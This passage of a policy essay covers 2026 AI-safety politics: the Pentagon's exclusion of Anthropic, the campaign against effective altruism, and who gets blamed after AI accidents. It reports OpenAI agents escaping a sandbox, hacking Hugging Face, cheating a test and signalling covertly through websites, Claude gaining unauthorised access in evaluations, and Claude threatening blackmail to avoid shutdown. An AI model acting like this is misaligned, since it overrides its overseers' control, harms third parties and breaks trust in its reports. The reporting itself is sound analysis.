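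The D.C. Circuit court of appeals ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the majority did not require a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent as well. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the government's evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation.

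The majority also found that the exclusion was unrelated to Anthropic's public advocacy of AI safety. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal to accept a particular contract term. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged this ruling, and the California judge's order against the other designation remained in force.

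The Pentagon had a real problem if it depended on a supplier that might refuse a lawful order. It could have solved much of this by buying from another supplier, as it did within hours, and the courts disagree about whether it was entitled to go further. Whatever the final ruling, this is not a clear case of scapegoating, because Hegseth acted on a danger he predicted rather than blaming Anthropic for harm that had already happened. The case matters more as a sign that a company can now lose government business over its safety policy.

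### Republicans who want safeguards

Republican opposition to a ban on state AI regulation suggests that the link with "woke AI" had not discredited safety across the American right. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* reported that the prospect of such a ban was making even the right nervous. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known about the provision when she voted for the bill and would have opposed it. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to remove the provision, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

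Senators agreed less than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate campaign for the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Many of the Republicans who objected were defending states' rights, children's safety online or, in the case of Tennessee's Marsha Blackburn, a law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Few mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. Their opposition shows that the party had not settled on opposing AI rules, but it is poor evidence of support for the AI safety community.

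In 2023 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that the government should license advanced AI, make companies liable for harm and require "safety brakes." Inserra, a libertarian, singles out this plan as one that rejects innovation in favour of government control, so he and a conservative populist like Hawley can disagree completely about the same safeguard. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release, with loss of control among the dangers examined.

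Senator Josh Hawley, who has spent years accusing technology companies of censoring conservatives, wants the government to test whether their AI systems can escape human control. In 2019 he introduced a bill that would have removed large platforms' legal protection for what users post unless they proved to the government that their moderation was politically neutral.

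## The US government's attack on effective altruism

In September 2026 the Trump administration began a public campaign against effective altruism. Officials and their allies presented fear of AI as the creed of a small, left-leaning, globalist movement, and argued that acting on it would give China the lead in AI. The campaign began within a week of two warnings, one from a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and the other from the company's chief executive.

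### From a resignation to a memo

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives," according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread had 173 million views by 25 September.

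Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before his shares would have vested at six. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a rival, but he expected competition to make developers cut corners. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes a CNN interview in which he said there was no risk of extinction "right now" because current models could not outsmart people. He feared later systems that would improve themselves faster than anyone could supervise them, and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

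According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. That reply made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee.

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of their models. He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

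1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

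Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk did not commit to any policy.

President Trump responded the next day by calling demands for AI regulation "treasonous" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. On Monday 14 September, while stock markets fell, he wrote six more posts about AI (Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*). He called the idea that AI would destroy the world "a HOAX" and himself "the Hoax Buster," and compared the warnings to the Russia investigation, his two impeachments and climate change. He blamed "Radical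 Left" Democrats, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message*. In another post, he wrote that people who warned about AI and opposed data centres were working for others, whom he did not name, who did not have America's interests in mind (Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*).

House Speaker Mike Johnson said that by "hoax" the president meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years." Coxon wrote only that AI could kill everyone, so by Johnson's account Trump was denying a claim Coxon had not made.

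The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, then targeted the movement itself. One of its accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting, and a White House account reposted it. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian," according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. By 17 September, Gold (2026) had described the posts as an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy, in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*.

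On 24 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in Axios that a memo against effective altruism had begun to circulate inside the White House that week (*Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*). A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote it. AFP and others have since called it a White House memo, which makes it sound more official than it was. According to Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the memo's title presents it as an opposition research file, meaning material a campaign gathers to discredit a rival.

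The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families, and possible machine minds before Americans. (Some EA members have argued that shrimp may be conscious.) The memo lists Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network. It also covers abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds," without directly connecting any of them to Dario Amodei. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety.

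### Would a slowdown help China?

The administration's most serious argument is that the safety measures EA supporters want would put the United States behind China. Trump said China had made clear it would "not stand in the way" of AI. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials also feared a slowdown would bring down a stock market that depends heavily on AI companies.

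Amodei's plan is open to this objection. His second step would slow only companies in democratic countries, and he wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order. If American developers slowed down first and Chinese developers did not, the American lead would shrink. Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but a two-year slowdown that China ignored would erase a six-month lead.

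He maintains that a coordinated slowdown could preserve the lead, and he wants to keep restricting exports to China. Whether he is right depends on how far ahead American companies are, whether China would make an agreement, and whether inspectors could catch it cheating. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI threatened national security, which was slight evidence that Beijing might be interested in an agreement. But he may have meant foreign AI, or dangers much smaller than extinction, so his warning does not show that China would accept limits on its own AI.

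None of these questions depends on whether Amodei is an effective altruist. An official could have rejected his plan as too risky without discussing anyone's philosophy, and that would have been a stronger reply than the slogans.

The critics also disagreed about who would gain from regulation. Vance and Sacks suspected AI companies of wanting rules that would shield them from competition. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy." The same rules can hardly both protect Anthropic from competitors and bankrupt it. Amodei's explanation is that building AI too fast would be reckless, and someone who believes that might accept a considerable loss of business.

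### A small, left-leaning, globalist movement

Sacks calls the organisations linked to EA a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and says the rules they promote would handicap the United States. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. In the remarks that Singer discusses, Michael did not explain what was dystopian about the movement's ideas.

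Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, made a fuller argument in a post comparing the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, Yáñez-Richards reports for the Spanish news agency EFE. Sankar wrote that the communist vanguard claimed special knowledge of where history was bound to go, and that the new vanguard claims special knowledge of where humanity will probably go. He argued that both conclude a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good.

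Sankar has identified a real weakness, because anyone who wants rules based on an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is asking others to trust their judgement. Nobody can check that estimate the way an engineer can check the strength of a bridge. But the comparison leaves out that Lenin's party seized power and banned its rivals, while Amodei asked elected governments to make rules that later governments could repeal. Specialists also help decide which medicines are safe to sell, and few people think this leads to communism.

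EA does lean left. A 2024 survey of the movement, which Forlini cites, found that 70% of respondents were left-leaning, 68.8% were male and 75% were white, with an average age of 32.4. Some members have argued for open borders. Critics can fairly point out that a group this uniform can easily overlook what would be obvious to outsiders. But the survey covered effective altruists, not everyone who is afraid of AI. Musk, who is not left-wing, agreed with Amodei's warning.

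"Globalist" refers to a real disagreement about ethics. Compact's *misanthropic altruism* traces the movement to Peter Singer's argument that distance makes no moral difference. It attributes EA's success partly to television, which showed people distant suffering, and partly to a postwar habit of treating loyalty to nation, family and religion as a source of fascism. Many people think they owe more to their own children and fellow citizens than to strangers, and a government does have special duties to its citizens. A nationalist can therefore understand EA and honestly object to it.

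The objection does not apply to warnings about extinction. An AI that killed everyone would kill Americans too, so a person who cared only about their own family would still want to prevent it. Impartiality matters more when effective altruists count the interests of people not yet born, but neither Coxon's thread nor Amodei's two reasons for slowing down relied on those interests.

The line about shrimp and families also misrepresents what most members want. According to Singer, 61% of the roughly 1,850 people who identified with EA in a 2024 survey would have devoted the movement's resources to reducing the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Singer thinks concern about AI has grown considerably since.

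### The "Anthropic knot"

The memo called the family and professional ties around Anthropic "the Anthropic knot." Most of these ties, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, are real. Karnofsky used to lead Open Philanthropy, which reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. According to Scribner, TIME found that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had close links to EA.

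Anthropic has played down its links to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles for Anthropic's model Claude, said EA was "not a theme of the organization." These statements describe how they see themselves and their company, and do not contradict the evidence about who founded, staffed and funded it. Critics would have had less to expose if Anthropic had acknowledged the links more fully.

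Still, the memo exaggerates Dario Amodei's part in effective altruism. AFP describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days, but MacAskill and Ord founded it. Amodei's past may help explain why he worried about AI sooner than most executives, but it has little bearing on whether he is right, because he based his essay on recent events that METR and OpenAI had documented publicly.

### Who spread the attack on X

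On 25 September, the newsletter Model Republic published Johnston's study of who was spreading these arguments on X. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and to find dozens of accounts that promoted the case against AI safety. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling EA a "doomer cult," connecting AI safety to the "woke left," criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

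Johnston reports that every line of attack had existed long before Coxon resigned and rose sharply right afterward. He thinks Amodei's essay explains the sudden interest in METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the government, including those of the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston also lists Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors, and the *All-In* podcast, which has links to the White House. But some of the heaviest posters, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger," had no known industry ties. A few, including Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

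The study is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation helped spread the attack. It cannot show how much of the backlash they caused, because Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting it. A study of all the critics might have found that most had no such ties, or that those with ties reached far more people than the rest.

The timing is also weak evidence of coordination. A thread with 173 million views would make many people post at once even if none had spoken beforehand. Johnston would need private messages, payments or shared drafts to show a common plan. The same problem weakens the case that The Stanford Review made against safety advocates. There is little doubt that the government's own accounts coordinated, since the White House publicly reposted the Pentagon's slogan.

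Johnston is a party to this dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies. OpenAI subpoenaed it and other nonprofits in 2025. He made a similar accusation in January in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), where he asked whether more than a dozen conservative influencers were being paid to oppose limits on chip exports to China. His allegiance does not invalidate his data, and he accepts that the well-funded groups on his own side deserve scepticism too. But he decided which posts counted as attacks, and someone sympathetic to the critics might have counted many of them as ordinary disagreement.

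### The campaign after September

The attacks continued through October and into November, mostly in conservative media. *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, published in the conservative student magazine The Harvard Salient, accuses national EA organisations of paying recent graduates to recruit students. These organisers allegedly attend classes without paying and pass as undergraduates. The magazine argues that the students they recruit get preference for jobs in government bodies that oversee AI. Political and religious groups also pay people to recruit on campuses, but students would have a fair complaint if the organisers hid who they were.

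Hot Air's column *Do Altruists Make the World a Better Place?* (8 November 2026) widens the charge to philanthropy in general. It calls EA a "new fad" and lists it alongside examples of charity that did harm, including forced sterilisation in poor countries and the ban on the insecticide DDT, which it blames for malaria deaths. Those policies predate EA by decades, and malaria nets are one of the movement's best-known causes.

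Writers on the left were also hostile to effective altruism, for other reasons. Futrelle (2026) wrote in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, that Trump had attacked the movement for its doomerism when its other excesses were far worse. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it to justify hoarding wealth. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous."

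The administration's policy was less hostile than its posts. Before the end of September, it had agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and leading AI companies had signed a voluntary White House accord that supported outside evaluation. In November, Amodei (2026) welcomed both steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed legislation that would include audits and limits on how far AI may improve itself. Despite the slogans, he also shared some views on China with the officials attacking him, writing that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

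### Replies from Singer and from outsiders

The memo describes Singer as the movement's philosophical authority, which he said exaggerated his importance. He complained that it collected his most controversial statements on subjects unrelated to EA, without giving his reasons for them or showing that the statements had influenced anyone in the movement. He also asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to making charity efficient.

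Singer's second reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), cites an estimate that donations through GiveWell's recommended charities would save more than 340,000 lives. This answers the claim that the movement neglects living people, but not the complaint that it neglects Americans. Singer also says he has never been an "AI doomer" and has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. He nonetheless thinks that controlling AI has become an urgent problem, and that making it a partisan issue will prevent the international cooperation it requires.

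Singer helped to inspire EA, so his defence of it is unsurprising. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, has no such reason to defend it. Like critics in the administration, she distrusts the AI companies, and she said people could not really believe anything "these self-interested billionaires say." But she also thought people should take the technology's dangers seriously, and she wanted strict regulation to address the harm AI companies had already done and prevent more.

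The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for urgent action against "unprecedented risks." On the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, Microsoft published a code of conduct requiring AI systems to stay subordinate to people, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was trying to promote a more optimistic view of AI. None of these people needed EA's philosophy to reach their conclusions, though they may have heard of the danger because of EA's members. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an EA conference in October, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even now.

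### Whom the blame relieves

Brandes's remark supports part of the accusation. EA did fund much of the early work on AI safety and helped make people afraid of AI. The officials' claim that a slowdown would benefit China is a forecast, not scapegoating.

Trump also blamed the people who warn about AI for trouble the industry was already in, including local opposition to data centres. The movement seems to have contributed little to that trouble. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and residents can object to one nearby without having heard of superintelligence. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* cites an August survey, before Coxon's resignation in September, in which 75% of the public opposed data centres in their own communities. The fall in the stock market followed statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, only one of whom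 had close ties to the movement.

The memo also attributes the opinions of a few people to everyone in EA. It holds a GiveWell donor responsible for an essay about shrimp, and Amodei for views on abortion that nobody has shown he holds. A slogan against effective altruism also harms safety researchers outside the movement, because it gives the public a reason to ignore them without hearing their evidence.

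Trump benefits from this blame. Data centres had become an issue in the November elections, and he had promoted them since the first days of his second term, when he announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI venture. Voters who believe that a cult or a foreign interest stirred up the opposition have less reason to blame him. According to The New Republic, his financial disclosures for 2026 also show purchases worth millions of dollars in Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects. The purchases do not prove why he wrote the posts, but he had money at stake when he called the fear a hoax.

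Members of Congress who would rather not regulate AI also benefit. Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety before it leads to legislation, and a legislator who accepts that a sect invented the anxiety does not have to decide what the law should require. OpenAI benefits too. Its agents carried out the break-in that Amodei cited as a reason for slowing down, yet the memo that reached the White House two months later singled out the head of a rival company.

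## Whether an AI accident or job losses would vindicate or discredit those who warned

In September 2026 Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, a claim that would be hard to maintain after a serious accident. But some of those who warn about AI also build it, test it or own shares in it, so such an accident could also turn people against AI safety advocates, who might expect it to settle the argument in their favour.

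### How accidents help people with a ready explanation

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how a subject reaches the top of a government's agenda. He described three mostly separate streams: the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A proposal has its best chance when the three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so people who already have a proposal do better than those who start writing one after a disaster. Kingdon observed that advocates often start with a favourite solution and wait for a problem to attach it to.

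Thomas Birkland applied this idea to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. Its harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress took little more than a year to pass an oil pollution law it had argued over for more than a decade.

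Birkland found that an event's effect depends largely on who is ready to explain it. Scientists and engineers could use each earthquake to press for better preparation, while hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates. Nuclear power had both organised defenders and critics, who fought over what an accident meant. AI is closest to nuclear power in this respect. Safety groups already have an explanation, that developers can't reliably control their systems, and bills to go with it. Their opponents are just as ready to argue that new rules would give China the lead.

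### Why people may turn on the messenger

People also tend to dislike whoever brings them bad news. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments that tested this. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of them in plain terms.

In one experiment, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether each participant won an extra $2. A colleague's only role was to read the number out, but participants who lost liked her less than winners did. In another, people imagined learning the result of a skin biopsy while two nurses were present. Bad news lowered their liking for the nurse who delivered it, but not for the nurse who was there to book the next appointment.

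The dislike was stronger when the news made little sense. People who imagined a three-hour flight delay rated the airline employee who announced it especially low if another plane had taken their departure slot. Participants also suspected the messenger's motives. Some could win 50 cents by guessing whether a Wall Street Journal headline would contain an odd or even number of words. Those who heard the next day that they had lost thought the researcher had hoped they would lose. John and colleagues found that people disliked the messenger less once they knew the messenger meant well.

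The results suggest that an AI accident would do the most harm to the people who warned of it if it surprised the public and the public already doubted their motives. Years of accusations about donors and marketing have given the public reasons for doubt. However, the experiments involved small stakes and measured how much people liked a messenger, not whether they would cut the messenger's funding or ignore the next warning.

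The messengers in the experiments were also not responsible for the bad news they delivered. Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger are in a different position, because Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the systems they both warn about, and Hubinger works there. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster, people who blamed them might well be right to hold them responsible. A professor who had given the same warning would be much closer to the nurse.

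### How one accident can drive two people apart

Suppose two people are considering three explanations of why advocates warn about AI. The advocates may be right about the danger, exaggerating it for their own benefit, or helping to cause it. Then a serious accident happens. The chance of such an accident was 0.6 if the advocates are right or are helping to cause the danger, and 0.3 if they are exaggerating it.

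A sympathetic observer starts out thinking that the advocates are probably right and almost certainly not to blame, while a suspicious one thinks they are probably either self-serving or part of the problem. Using Bayes' rule, each observer multiplies their starting belief in each of the three explanations by the chance of the accident if that explanation were true, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. For the sympathetic observer, the products are 0.30, 0.135 and 0.03, which add up to 0.465, so their updated belief in the first explanation is 0.30 divided by 0.465, or about 0.65.

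| Explanation | Chance of the accident | Sympathetic observer, before and after | Suspicious observer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates are right | 0.6 | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.10 → 0.13 |
| Advocates are self-serving | 0.3 | 0.45 → 0.29 | 0.50 → 0.33 |
| Advocates helped cause it | 0.6 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.40 → 0.53 |

The sympathetic observer is now fairly convinced that the advocates were right, while the suspicious observer now thinks it more likely than not that they helped cause the accident. Both applied the same rule to the same event, and neither reasoned badly. Both also now think it less likely that the advocates were merely self-serving.

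The accident was equally likely whether the advocates were right or had helped to cause it, so it is not evidence for one explanation over the other. The suspicious observer thought the second explanation four times as likely as the first before the accident, and still does. Only details of how the accident happened could change that ratio. An investigation might blame a decision by the developer. If that finding had a probability of 0.2 given that the advocates helped to cause the accident, and 0.8 otherwise, it would lower the suspicious observer's belief that they helped to cause it from 0.53 to about 0.22. But it would also raise the observer's belief that they are self-serving from 0.33 to about 0.56.

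All these numbers are invented, and in reality the explanations can overlap. A person can be right that AI is dangerous and still have made it more dangerous. Marcus makes roughly this accusation in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that people who wanted to slow down artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) gave the companies free publicity by warning that it was near. In his view they also helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival, which made officials eager to use unreliable systems in war. His argument about publicity is plausible, but he does not measure how much the warnings added to the interest that ChatGPT had already created.

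### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best real test so far. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, in a sandbox meant to isolate them from outside systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) reports that the models escaped, broke into Hugging Face's systems and went undetected for days. They also compromised a customer of another company, Modal.

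OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. The company said the system was trying to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Reuters later found that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without authorisation, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

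Most of the blame went to OpenAI. Dozens of public interest groups and academics told Congress that the incident arose from the company's own choices about the system's capabilities, goal and safeguards. Branch called it a "foreseeable governance failure" and noted that OpenAI had intentionally left some safeguards off. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, said that OpenAI had been "reckless" to continue testing after it detected rogue behaviour, and that it had redacted important details from its account. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California for violating the state's computer-access law. The nonprofit did not seek money but asked for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's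 systems.

OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but did not blame the people who had warned. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the incident was an important moment for AI safety and a warning about more capable systems, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The main attempts to use the story against safety advocates came later, from The Stanford Review and the September campaign against effective altruism.

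Branch also said that researchers had warned for years that capable AI could find and combine security flaws on its own, while policymakers treated this as a problem for the future. The break-in vindicated that warning, but it gave much weaker support to the claim that AI may kill everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) accepted that the incidents had happened but blamed the humans who had encouraged the behaviour and stopped watching. It quoted Michael Vermeer of RAND as saying that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they rest on assumptions nobody can test. He and his colleagues had written that such threats "cannot be ruled out."

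The column agrees with safety researchers more than its headline suggests. A standard example of what they fear is an agent that breaks into another company because its developers gave it a goal and failed to supervise it. The disagreement is over whether the same failure in a much more capable system could become unstoppable, and an incident that OpenAI eventually contained can't settle that.

### The bills and hearings that followed

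Members of both parties cited the break-in, mostly to support measures they already had reason to favour. Kingdon would expect advocates to do this when a policy window opens.

| Proposal | Who promoted it | What it would do | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require developers to be able to shut their models down quickly | FedScoop |
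| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), with Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Create federal oversight of AI | FedScoop |
| More resources for CAISI | Obernolte | Strengthen the government's centre for testing AI | FedScoop |
| Ban on superintelligent AI | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Also pause advanced development until a regulator sets safety rules | Business Standard |
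| Product liability for AI | Hawley | Make developers pay for the damage their systems cause | Liu |

FedScoop doubted that a Republican Congress would investigate on the advice of liberal groups. But Hawley sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions on 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and one day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley used the recent warnings of existential risk to bolster his inquiry. Hawley himself cited "new, disturbing evidence" about the breach. The accident and the warning probably reinforced each other, and we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

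Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, which Sam Altman declined to attend. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that agents now do so much so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI to watch other AI. The Los Angeles Times dismissed talk of extinction that day, but senators in both parties treated Painter, a leading safety evaluator, as an expert. Several of them backed his call for more public reporting of incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

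The safety community got the hearing because it had been proved right, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next and had not yet led to a law. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would benefit China, and Hawley's demand for strict liability put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. According to Business Standard, a bipartisan Senate group recommended at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards in 2024, and Congress did little about it.

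### Accidents that happen during safety tests

OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of whether they were dangerous. Anthropic has also described four incidents in which versions of its model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during such tests. It found three by scanning about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan missed some records, and the company found the fourth, from January 2026, only while preparing material for METR.

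A critic could reasonably object that without the tests there would have been no break-ins. Developers have to give a model a hacking task to measure how well it hacks, and a badly isolated test can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. But a developer that skipped the test might release the same model to millions of people without knowing what it could do. Whoever designs and runs a test is responsible for isolating it. OpenAI designed and ran its own tests, and METR and Redwood Research only investigated afterwards. Outsiders who hear that a "safety test" went wrong may not distinguish the company from the investigators.

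The 1986 Chernobyl disaster also began during a safety test, which was meant to check whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. Soviet officials mainly blamed the operators, who were easy to identify, and a court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, to ten years in prison. It took until 1992 for the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers to revise their earlier account and put much more weight on flaws in the reactor's design.

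Evaluators can also attract suspicion by designing tests to impress. In 2025 Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down. Claude threatened blackmail in up to 96% of runs. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The result may still be informative, since the model did choose blackmail. But after a real accident, anyone who wanted to dismiss the evaluators could quote this to argue that they stage frightening scenes for politicians.

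### Whom people blame for lost jobs

Job losses fit Birkland's definition badly. They build up over years and across many employers, so the public doesn't learn of them all at once. Their cause can also be disputed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that chief executives behind a series of layoffs in the first half of 2026 were using AI as an easy excuse, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so Huang has an interest in saying this. But if he is right, the executives blamed AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway.

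In a Pew survey cited by TechRadar, 71% of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May and found that large majorities thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power and to replace workers. Two thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. An October poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found concern about jobs across both parties and little confidence in either party to manage AI.

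Another American survey, reported in *Les Américains considèrent l'IA comme un facteur d'inégalité des richesses*, came closer to the question of blame. In it, 55% agreed that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates. That was almost twice the share who preferred to let companies earn whatever the market allows. Close to 60% would rather help workers who lose their jobs to AI than give companies incentives to stay ahead of other countries, as would half of Trump voters.

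None of these polls included a question about safety researchers, so they can't rule out that some people would blame the researchers. But they suggest that the public would first be angry at the companies and the government.

Amodei is exposed to that anger because he both predicted the losses and sells the product. In May 2025 he gave Axios his forecast about entry-level office jobs and said unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. Huang said the next month that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the company had seen no evidence for the forecast. In 2026 Altman admitted that OpenAI had been wrong about AI's social and economic effects but played down talk of a "jobs apocalypse," and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted a labour shortage instead.

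The longest version of Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so it's too early to say who was right. If the jobs disappear, he could fairly say that he gave governments time to prepare, though an office worker who lost a job to Claude could also fairly object that he kept selling it after his warning.

Researchers who study loss of control have said much less about employment, so job losses could lead people to accuse them of worrying about the wrong thing. The Los Angeles Times argues that warnings of extinction distract from job losses and environmental damage from data centres. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign that the warnings distract readers in this way. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Job losses might therefore make the public more receptive to warnings about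 loss of control, even though the researchers who gave those warnings had not predicted the job losses.

### Violence attributed to warnings

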